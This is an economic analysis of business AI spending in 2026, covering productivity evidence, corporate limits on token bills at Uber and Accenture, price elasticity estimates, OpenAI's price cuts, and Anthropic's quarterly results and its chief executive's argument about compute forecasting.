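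Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation on the researchers' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, such as labor and machines). This comparison can mislead if how well a plant is doing affects whether it adopts AI.

The researchers therefore made a second estimate, based on whether a lack of AI skills had kept a plant from adopting AI, and found a loss of roughly 44%. That number applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on AI skills, and the researchers don't think it is typical of firms that were well prepared. The estimate also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only by preventing AI use, which may not be true.

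The dip seems to have been at least partly real, since plants with more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came as they dropped management practices that had worked well. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

Early adopters that survived later did better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Firms that used more AI also added jobs, while manufacturing as a whole lost them.

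This is the best evidence for a J-curve within firms, but it has large gaps. The researchers don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data ends in 2022, so they can't say when the gains overtook the losses. The later gains also apply only to plants that survived. If AI caused two in every hundred adopters to close, their lost output would cancel out a 2% rise among the rest. And factories in 2021 used AI for tasks such as spotting defects, which are very different from what a chatbot or coding agent does.

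### How the J-curve could be wrong

People can use a theory of early losses and later gains to excuse any disappointing result unless it sets a deadline for the gains. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% by about the end of 2028, which can serve as that deadline. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If the reported gain is still around 0.3% by the end of 2028, delay will be a poor explanation.

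Researchers should be able to test the theory sooner by comparing firms that started at different times. If the theory is right, firms that reorganized around AI in 2023 should have gained much more than similar firms that began in 2025. If the early starters have gained no more, the delayed gains may not come.

The theory also ties later gains to earlier effort, so firms that only hand out subscriptions should see little dip and little rise. The J-curve therefore can't easily explain small gains in general, because Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms' adoption was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions, and most such firms haven't started on the curve.

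### Why spending rose faster than measured gains

Timing explains part of the puzzle. The executives answered the surveys around the end of 2025, about the previous three years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by about $100 billion over the next ten months, so the surveys can't be used to judge whether that extra spending was worthwhile.

The typical firm also spends little on AI. The median Ramp customer that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, or about $196 a year. For a firm with sales of $200,000 per employee, a productivity gain of 0.29% adds $580 in sales per employee. If 40 cents of each extra dollar is left after materials and other costs, the firm gains $232 per employee, slightly more than it spends. So a gain too small for most executives to notice could justify a few subscriptions.

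It couldn't justify what the heaviest users pay. The median firm in Ramp's top 1% spent about $122,000 per employee a year, which is as much as many salaries. AI has to do nearly another employee's work for each person on staff, or the firm loses money on it. These firms account for 80% of the two labs' revenue on Ramp, but a survey that counts every firm once will include very few of them.

There are four common explanations for why businesses spend on AI before they have measured gains from it, and they imply different outcomes when contracts come up for renewal.

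| Explanation | What buyers should do at renewal |
|---|---|
| The gains are real but delayed | Renew despite weak results, with the earliest adopters expanding first |
| The gains are mostly in software work | Expand for programmers, and keep or cut cheap seats for everyone else |
| Firms are experimenting | Cancel many projects after the first term and expand a few |
| Firms fear falling behind | Renew for as long as their rivals do, then cut at about the same time |

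The software explanation has the most support, since programming accounts for most of the AI spending that Ramp can classify and most of the heavy use of Claude. It also explains how AI revenue could rise quickly while nine in ten executives noticed no effect, since most firms write little software. However, there is no study of whether the heaviest spenders earn the money back.

Experiments were probably common in 2025, and NANDA's figures, which may not be reliable, are consistent with many firms looking at AI tools and few keeping them. But experiments alone can't easily explain Anthropic's retention rate of about 900%, which counts customers who left as spending nothing. A firm might spend nine times as much to run a larger test, but few would do so after a test that failed.

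It is hard to tell from outside whether delay or fear explains the spending, because in both cases firms pay before they have results. In the Wharton survey, 88% of leaders planned to spend more the next year but only about 75% reported positive returns, so at least about 13% planned to increase spending without having reported a positive return. A year later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that spending was still rising while most organizations waited for significant results.

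Fear of falling behind can be rational. If every law firm drafts contracts faster with AI and competition pushes down their fees, the clients get the benefit and no firm reports a higher profit. Yet a firm that stopped using AI would have higher costs than its rivals and lose business. That kind of demand could last for years without buyers reporting a gain. If the fear is mistaken, however, a few prominent companies that cut back without harm could persuade many others to follow.

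Renewals of products sold by the seat will be a slow test of these explanations, because many of those contracts run for years. Usage-based spending, which brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, is a much faster test, because customers can reconsider it whenever they look at the monthly bill.

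## Businesses that limit their AI bills

Executives had been encouraging staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". In 2026, after their companies had spent millions of dollars, some switched to "tokenminning" and limited their monthly AI bills, according to Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026).

A company may limit its AI spending because it has run out of work worth giving to AI, in which case lower prices won't make it use more. Or it may have plenty of work left that is too expensive to give to AI at current prices, and it will use more once prices fall.

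### Uber's coding budget

The ride-hailing company Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025. By April 2026, it had used up its AI budget for the whole year. 虎嗅网's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI coding tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each. (Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, first writes that Uber ran through its "IT budget", but later calls it the AI budget, which agrees with the other reports.)

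Uber hasn't disclosed the amount. 虎嗅网 estimated $24 million for the four months by assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. At that rate, a full year would cost $72 million, or about 2% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Uber could afford the tools, but it had badly underestimated how much its engineers would use them.

Uber then limited spending on each coding tool to $1,500 per employee per month, according to *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for an exception. Most engineers were probably spending less than $1,500 already, so the limit mainly affected the heaviest users. Someone who used both Claude Code and Cursor, a rival tool, could still spend $3,000 a month.

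Uber also made each job cheaper. It sent small tasks to less expensive models, tried open-weight models (which anyone with suitable chips can download and run), and showed engineers the running cost of each session. It limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even on models that could handle a million.

Uber's weekly requests to AI agents rose 9.4-fold between February and August, but its total AI spending had been fairly stable since April, according to the company's engineering blog. If requests grew at a steady pace, they more than quadrupled after April, so the average cost per request must have fallen by over three-quarters. For a single model, Uber measured a drop of only 34% from the peak. Most of the saving therefore probably came from cheaper models and small automated jobs making up a larger share of requests.

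### Why the bills were hard to predict

A company that buys seats knows what it will pay for the year, but with usage billing, the cost depends on thousands of decisions by employees and, increasingly, by AI agents. Uber calculates its spending by multiplying six numbers: AI users, sessions per user, exchanges per session, model calls per exchange, tokens per call, and the price per token.

Small errors in a forecast like this multiply. If each of the six numbers turns out 20% higher than planned, the bill is three times the planned amount. Uber missed its budget by about that much.

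Agents make the middle terms especially uncertain. An agent repeatedly takes a step, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and it usually sends the model the whole history of the job each time. Suppose a job begins with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, and each step adds 5,000. The model reads 1.35 million tokens over 20 steps and 4.7 million over 40. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the total by about three and a half, and nobody knows in advance how many steps a difficult bug will take.

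Labs charge much less for text that the model has recently read and cached, or stored for reuse. Uber's cached text expired after five minutes, and its engineers often paused for longer than that. Uber extended the period to an hour so that it paid full price for the same text less often.

Agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chat, according to the newsletter post *The Anthropic Pricing Shift Is a Signal, Not a Surprise*. This is a loose estimate, but a company that budgeted for 5 times as many tokens and used 30 times as many would pay six times what it expected.

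Finance departments also lacked the means to track the spending. J.R. Storment, who runs the FinOps Foundation, a group for people who manage technology costs, said that tracking a large company's cloud costs involves hundreds of millions of rows of data a month, while tracking tokens involves trillions. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, also describes an unnamed firm that received a $500 million bill for Claude because managers had forgotten to set limits. That story calls for some caution because Anthropic's revenue from all its customers was only $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the summary doesn't give the period that the bill covered.

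### Accenture's $29 allowance

In October 2026, the consulting firm Accenture limited employees to spending $29 a month on Claude. Some who had been spending as much as $1,000 were looking for ways to keep their access, according to *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026).

Accenture pays the $29 centrally, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (2026), and an employee who needs more has to get the money from a project or team budget. Heavy use can therefore continue if someone responsible for a budget decides the work is worth paying for. A consultant may easily get approval to use Claude on a client's software but may have to stop using it to experiment.

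Even $29 is more than most firms spend. The median business that pays for AI through Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October. If Accenture offered the allowance to as many people as have Copilot seats there, and they all spent it in full, Anthropic would receive nearly $260 million a year.

Strict limits on heavy users make sense if the last few hundred dollars spent on them add little output. InternetUA cites data from Jellyfish, a company that measures software teams' work, showing that the developers who used AI most were twice as productive but consumed ten times the resources. A manager who halved these developers' AI allowance might lose much less than half of their output. However, the most productive developers may choose to use more AI, so the comparison can't show how much the extra spending added.

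### When a price cut raises revenue

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. It is normally negative, because quantity falls when price rises, but economists often leave out the minus sign. A small price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above 1, because quantity grows by a larger percentage than the price falls, and lowers revenue if elasticity is below 1.

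Large cuts need a larger response than this rule suggests. When a price falls by 50%, quantity has to rise by 100% just to keep revenue the same. Suppose a lab sells 100 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million and then halves its price:

| Situation | Price per million tokens | Tokens wanted (trillions) | Tokens sold (trillions) | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $5.00 | 100 | 100 | $500 million |
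| Weak response | $2.50 | 150 | 150 | $375 million |
| Strong response | $2.50 | 250 | 250 | $625 million |
| Strong response, but capacity is full | $2.50 | 250 | 100 | $250 million |

The weak response corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 and the strong one to about 1.3. If the lab was already using all its chips, the strong response doesn't help, because the lab can't serve the new orders. Its revenue halves and a long queue forms. An outsider who saw the queue might conclude that the lab was short of compute, when it had set its price too low.

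A lab with no spare chips may still have good reason to cut its price if it has become more efficient. If each token takes half as much compute as before, the lab can produce 200 trillion tokens on the same chips, sell them all at $2.50 per million and still take in $500 million. A price cut on its own is poor evidence that a lab has idle capacity.

Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit either. With the strong response, revenue rises by $125 million, but costs rise by $150 million if each million tokens costs $1 to serve.

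### Estimates of how buyers respond

The most careful estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the marketplace OpenRouter to study companies that host the same open-weight models at different prices. Differences in model quality therefore can't explain why one host sells more of a given model than another.

Ignoring differences between models gives an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The paper's preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so we can't be sure the true figure is above 1.

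Even an elasticity of 1.11 wouldn't mean that cheaper AI raises the industry's revenue, because a host that cuts its price attracts customers from other hosts as well as new use. If every host cut its price together, customers would have no reason to switch, and total use would grow by less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's elasticity is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response came from software rather than customers.

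Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 analyzed a million records of business customers' use of Claude from that August. More expensive tasks were more common, because programming is both expensive and popular. After allowing for the type of task, Anthropic found that a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. On that estimate, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%.

Anthropic called this a preliminary exploration, and it compares different tasks rather than the same task before and after a price change. The report also states that it doesn't measure how customers respond to competitors' prices. A company might keep using AI to review contracts at any price, but quickly move all of that work to a cheaper lab.

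Ramp's data from October 2026 allow a newer, rough estimate. Among businesses that track their tokens with Ramp, use rose 37% in four weeks while spending rose 9%, so the average price they paid per token fell by about 20%. If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the elasticity was about 1.4. But at the tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated in May, use would have risen 19% in four weeks anyway, and the remaining growth implies an elasticity of about 0.6. That figure may be too low, since falling prices must have caused some of the tenfold growth.

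| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Effect of a halved price on use | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks on Claude, August 2025 | 0.29 | +22% | –39% |
| Businesses on Ramp, October 2026, after subtracting earlier growth | about 0.6 | +52% | –24% |
| Hosts of the same open-weight model, 2025 | 1.11 | +116% | +8% |

The last two columns assume that elasticity stays constant through a large price change, which none of these estimates can confirm.

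All three also measure short-term responses to price changes. Demirer and colleagues stress that firms may need time to decide whether and how to use AI, so a lasting fall in prices could eventually increase use much more. Consistent with this, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while spending on AI rose many times over. But models also became much more capable over those years, so we can't attribute the growth to lower prices alone.

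Customers can also respond to lower prices by switching to more capable models. OpenRouter's customers kept doing this during 2025, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed. In a 2026 version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the researchers conclude that firms used price declines to upgrade and not only to save money. These upgrades protect the labs' revenue from falling prices, but only while a better model is worth paying extra for.

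### New use and use taken from rivals

A price cut can raise one lab's revenue while shrinking the industry's. Suppose two labs each sell 100 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, and one of them halves its price. It now sells 220 trillion tokens, its rival sells 20 trillion, and total use rises by 20%. The lab that cut its price takes in $550 million, 10% more than before. But the two labs' combined revenue falls from $1 billion to $650 million.

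Demirer and colleagues tracked use of AI models on OpenRouter around the release of new ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other labs' models barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that Google released the same month, grew quickly without visibly reducing use of competing models. It seems to have brought in new use, perhaps because it made simple, high-volume jobs affordable.

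But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. If a developer switched from buying directly from Google to buying through OpenRouter, their usage would look like new demand. The researchers also had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a popular app joining OpenRouter that week.

Ordinary businesses may switch models less readily than developers on OpenRouter. On Microsoft's Azure cloud in mid-2025, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. Azure offered few models from rival labs then, which limits what we can infer about firms' willingness to switch. Switching was probably easier by October 2026, when many of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic.

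### The price cuts of late 2026

OpenAI cut its prices at least four times in three months, mostly on its smaller models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price cut | New price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | about 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | – |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 20% | – |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | at least half, from its predecessor's price | $0.10 / $0.50 |
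| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | at least half, from its predecessor's price | $2 / $10 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | half, from its predecessor's price | $1 / $5 |

The July figures come from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), and the August cut comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). The September prices come from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and the October price comes from 第一财经's *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026).

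These cuts were unusually fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that the price of the cheapest class of models had been halving about every 13 months. At that pace, a 90% cut would take more than three and a half years, but Luna's input price fell 90%, from $1 to $0.10, in less than two months. Du found no clear decline in the price of the most advanced models. OpenAI likewise kept the price of GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, at ten times that of GPT-6.1 Terra.

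OpenAI said it could lower prices because it had made its models cheaper to run. Competition was also pushing prices down, since customers were worried about their bills and Chinese developers were offering cheaper models (The News International, *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses seek lower AI costs*, 2026). Both explanations are plausible, because a lab that becomes more efficient can keep the savings as profit, but it has more reason to pass them on when customers can switch to a competitor.

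Some of the cuts could not directly bring in extra revenue. OpenAI also reduced how much of a subscriber's allowance Luna and Terra used, so people on fixed-price plans got more work for the same fee.

The cost of a finished task can fall by more than the price of a token. GPT-6.1 Terra cost half as much per token as its predecessor but about a third as much per task in one test of professional work, which implies that it also used about a third fewer tokens per task. Revenue would stay the same only if customers gave it about three times as many tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, so it would need about two-thirds more tasks to bring in the same revenue.

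Both labs had strong and weak months of sales after cutting prices, but new models came out with almost every price change, so we can't tell how much price affected sales.

OpenAI's July price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna could provide a much cleaner test, because the model itself did not change. Fradkin (2025) argued in *Demand for LLMs* that researchers need this kind of price change to measure demand properly, but labs that keep their models private rarely made them in 2025. Comparing Luna's daily use before and after July 30 would give better evidence than any of the estimates above, provided that nothing else important happened that week.

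### Chinese open-weight models

Many of the cheapest alternatives come from China. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can host such a model, so the developer can't keep the price high. Some of these models have more than 20 competing hosts.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than private models with similar test scores. A company that moved a quarter of its tokens to a model at a tenth of the price would cut its bill by more than a fifth. With savings that large, it's surprising how many buyers stayed with private models. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular private model for coding. (The study's introduction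 instead puts the share below 30% throughout.)

Buyers evidently care about things that test scores don't measure. A wrong answer can cost a company far more than the tokens that produced it, and some companies may distrust a foreign model or want a supplier who will provide support. But these figures are a year old and cover models from every country. The committee chairs' report suggests that resistance to Chinese models has weakened since then, although a list of companies that use them wouldn't show how much work the models do.

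When a company moves work from Claude to a cheaper open-weight model, Anthropic loses revenue, but the work still requires chips. A cloud company that hosts the open-weight model may gain a customer. Such switching could therefore leave AI labs with too little demand even during a global shortage of computing capacity.

### Whether the demand comes back

Uber hadn't run out of uses for AI. Its agents handled several times as many requests in August as in April, so demand for tokens grew quickly once each request became cheaper. But Uber's total spending stayed about the same, so Anthropic and Uber's other suppliers presumably earned little more.

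A customer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1. If the price halves, the customer buys twice as many tokens and pays the same total. Price cuts can win such a customer from a rival, but they can't increase its total AI spending until someone approves a bigger budget.

Budgets did seem to be growing. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. Those averages give large employers more weight. If firms spent the 2026 average on every private-sector worker, the total would be about $280 billion. That is more than twice OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in October, so the average must include a lot of spending on things other than their models. The bank published the results in May, before some companies introduced their limits.

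Even with limits, Uber was on course to spend roughly three times its original AI budget in 2026. It used up the year's budget in about four months, and its spending then levelled off instead of falling. Accenture's rule was stricter and could reduce spending a lot if project managers refuse to pay, but it also allows use that someone considers worth the money.

The limits are therefore better evidence that businesses object to the price of AI than that they want no more of it. Customers will probably buy many more tokens as prices fall, but existing estimates give little reason to expect that price cuts alone will raise the labs' revenue within a few months.

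Customers' spending limits matter less to a lab when demand exceeds its capacity. When Uber capped its engineers' spending, Anthropic had more orders than it could comfortably serve, so it could sell any capacity Uber left unused to other customers. By late summer, Anthropic's growth had nearly stopped, and a cap at a large customer was more likely to reduce Anthropic's sales. Large companies usually set budgets once a year, so those that overspent in 2026 will have to decide for 2027 whether to make the higher spending permanent.

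## What decides when Anthropic and OpenAI make money

AI labs order most of their compute a year or more ahead, so they can't cut costs nearly as fast as a customer that overspends on AI can cut its use, which it can do the next month. A small error in forecasting sales can therefore decide whether a lab makes a profit or a loss, and Anthropic had both within six months.

### Anthropic's spring profit and summer loss

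Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before financing items and tax. The second quarter was the company's only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic published the third-quarter results on November 2 in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

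| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | –$1.7 billion | about –$0.6 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion (19% of revenue) |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | –$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion (15% of revenue) |

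The first-quarter results are Anthropic's six-month and nine-month totals minus the later quarters. The adjusted dollar amounts for the other two quarters are revenue multiplied by the margins Nolan reports.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

Buying compute short-term cost Anthropic much less than $5 billion extra, because it would have had to pay long-term prices for that capacity anyway. Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" but doesn't say how much. If it had paid 11% less for its short-term compute, it would have broken even.

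A large premium is plausible. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Bloomberg that offers for short-term capacity were so high that renting out Meta's compute might sometimes make more sense than using it, according to the newsletter ARPU. Anthropic rents the Memphis data center for $3.75 billion a quarter, which would be three-quarters of the $5 billion if Anthropic counts the rental as short-term. Anthropic might do so because either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

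The donation charge used no cash, so Anthropic presumably gives shares to match its employees' gifts. Without the charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Adjusted operating profit leaves out this charge and stock pay, the shares that employees receive as part of their compensation. Leaving out stock pay is more questionable. It uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' share of the business, and without it Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries.

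The treatment of stock pay also affects whether the margin seems to have fallen. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. But if we remove only the donation charge and count stock pay as a cost, the operating margin was about 8.4% in both quarters. (The second quarter may have included smaller charges of the same kind, which would make its true margin a little higher.)

By the adjusted measure, growth became much less profitable. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, and about 40 cents of each extra dollar became adjusted operating profit. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but only about 6 cents of each extra dollar became profit by this measure.

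### What Anthropic spends on compute

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 吕, more than in the whole first half of the year. The company earned far more per dollar of compute than in 2025, but slightly less than in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
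| January–June 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.50 |
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| January–June 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.82 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

If Anthropic had still earned $1.82 per dollar of compute, instead of $1.72, it would have spent about $550 million less on compute for the same revenue, a saving about as large as its entire operating loss.

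Press reports disagree about how much of this spending went to research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a total for all compute and infrastructure that is smaller than Kahn's research figure alone. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion for serving customers is right and was all for compute, research compute was at most about $6.5 billion.

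### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was 41 times its operating loss. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a startup $1 billion in return for a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the startup's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, those shares are worth $3 billion. If the startup carries the note at its current value, it must record that it owes $3 billion and count the $2 billion increase as an expense. This makes its reported loss larger, even though it hasn't paid anyone.

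Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, including $94 billion from this kind of adjustment. About $72 billion of the adjustment fell in the first half, so the remaining $22 billion or so made up more than 90% of the third quarter's net loss.

The expense reflects a real loss to others, since the noteholders will own shares that would otherwise have belonged to them. But it doesn't affect whether selling AI covers the cost of making it. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, so these charges should soon end.

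Cash is a better guide to how long a company can keep going. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

### Amodei's argument that profit depends on forecasting

In February 2026, before any of these results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how he thinks AI labs make money in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doesn't think they follow the path people often expect of a startup, which loses money for years while it grows and then becomes profitable for good (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

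He argues that a lab has to reserve data centers a year or two before it uses them, so it must guess how much customers will buy. When the data centers open, the lab has to pay for them whether or not the customers have come. It serves whoever wants to buy and uses the remaining compute for research, so demand determines how much of its compute earns revenue.

Amodei's example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half for research and half for customers, and every dollar of compute spent on customers brings in three dollars of revenue. If demand is as expected, the lab earns $150 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion. The other rows of this table change the demand and leave everything else the same:

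| Demand compared with the forecast | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | –$25 billion |
| A third less | $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| As forecast | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 40% more | $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

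Costs are the same in every row, so each dollar of unexpected revenue adds a dollar of profit. A lab that overestimates its revenue loses money but can do more research than it planned, while one that underestimates it makes a large profit but falls behind on research.

The lab in this example keeps two-thirds of its revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers, so its gross margin is two-thirds. It makes a profit whenever research takes less than two-thirds of its compute. More generally, a lab whose only cost is compute is profitable when research's share of that compute is smaller than the lab's gross margin.

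Patel objected that labs choose the half-and-half split, and that if research is as valuable as Amodei believes, a lab should spend more than half its compute on it and accept a loss. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% makes the research budget only 1.4 times as large, which improves the next model slightly, and the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on customers or engineers. He claimed only that the best share is far from both 0% and 100%, not that it is 50%.

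He also explained why Anthropic didn't order much more compute, even though he expected extremely capable AI within a few years. Its annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion. Another two years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute for that date and its revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of its compute bill.

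### How the argument fits Anthropic's results

The second quarter fits Amodei's argument well. The Next Web and Augment report that Anthropic had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $559 million. Actual revenue was 6% above the forecast, and operating profit was 74% above it. Each extra dollar of revenue added about 63 cents of profit, as we'd expect of a company whose costs are mostly fixed.

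The third quarter fits Amodei's example less well. In the example, a lab makes more money when demand exceeds its plans, but Anthropic made a loss that quarter even though it had more demand than it had planned for.

Anthropic had clearly ordered too little long-term compute. Amodei told Patel in February that the amount it had bought "won't capture the full 10x a year", and revenue then grew faster than tenfold a year. At exactly that pace, annualized revenue would have risen from $10 billion in January to about $38 billion at the end of July and $68 billion at the end of October. It was actually $65 billion and $81 billion.

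Amodei's example leaves out what Anthropic then did. His lab can only take compute from research when too many customers arrive, but Anthropic could also rent more at short notice. Suppose his lab sees 40% more demand than it forecast and needs compute that would have cost $20 billion if ordered in advance:

| What the lab does | Extra compute bill | Revenue | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
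| Turns the extra customers away | 0 | $150 billion | $50 billion | 33% |
| Takes compute from research | 0 | $210 billion | $110 billion | 52% |
| Rents at twice the long-term price | $40 billion | $210 billion | $70 billion | 33% |
| Rents at three times the long-term price | $60 billion | $210 billion | $50 billion | 24% |

Renting computing capacity at up to three times the long-term price is at least as profitable for a lab as turning customers away. But above twice the long-term price, the lab's margin falls below what it had planned. Underestimating demand can therefore raise a lab's profit in dollars while lowering its margin. This matches Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter figures, in which profit rose by about $0.3 billion and the margin fell by four percentage points.

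Another possible explanation for the third quarter fits Amodei's original argument better. Anthropic's sales grew by about a third each month until July, then almost stopped growing. If it rented compute in early summer for customers it expected in August and September, it had underestimated demand in the winter and then overestimated it in the summer. Part of the $5 billion would then have paid for capacity that earned little. The public figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of the short-term compute served customers.

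Amodei's example also leaves out every cost except compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7.1 billion, which the example would count as profit. But its other costs, including salaries, the donation charge and the cut that cloud companies take of sales they handle, were almost $7.7 billion. To make a profit, a lab therefore needs revenue well above its compute costs.

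### Whether each model pays for itself

Amodei also argued that labs can have a sound business while losing money, because each model earns back what it cost. In his illustration, a lab spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. In that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion.

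Whether the company makes money in that year depends on how much larger the next training budget is:

| Cost of training the next model | Company's result for the year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$2 billion |
| $3 billion | 0 |
| $10 billion | –$7 billion |

On these numbers, a lab is profitable as long as the cost of training grows less than threefold from one model to the next. Amodei expects this growth to slow eventually, because compute has been growing about threefold a year and the economy can't grow nearly that fast.

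Patel objected that training the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one. A lab that stopped training new models would have good margins for perhaps two months, until rivals released something better. Anthropic's sales support him, since more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

Anthropic's second quarter partly answers the objection. The $974 million was the whole company's operating profit after it had paid for research and for training its next models. Anthropic had told investors that it would be profitable from 2028, so its customers were covering those costs sooner than it had planned. But this is only one quarter of results, and by Amodei's reasoning, the profit may also mean that customers used compute that Anthropic would have liked to use for research.

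Patel then asked what happens when progress slows. A lab can charge high prices because its model is better than the alternatives. If all models became equally good, competition might push prices down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to pay for training.

Amodei doesn't expect that, because he thinks only three or four companies will be able to afford to compete, as in cloud computing. He referred to Cournot competition, a model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce, and prices stay above cost because every firm knows that producing more would lower the price. In the simplest version, the gross margin is one divided by the product of the number of firms and the price elasticity of demand. With three equal firms and an elasticity of 1, each keeps a third of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. He added that AI models differ from each other more than cloud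 services do, which should also protect prices.

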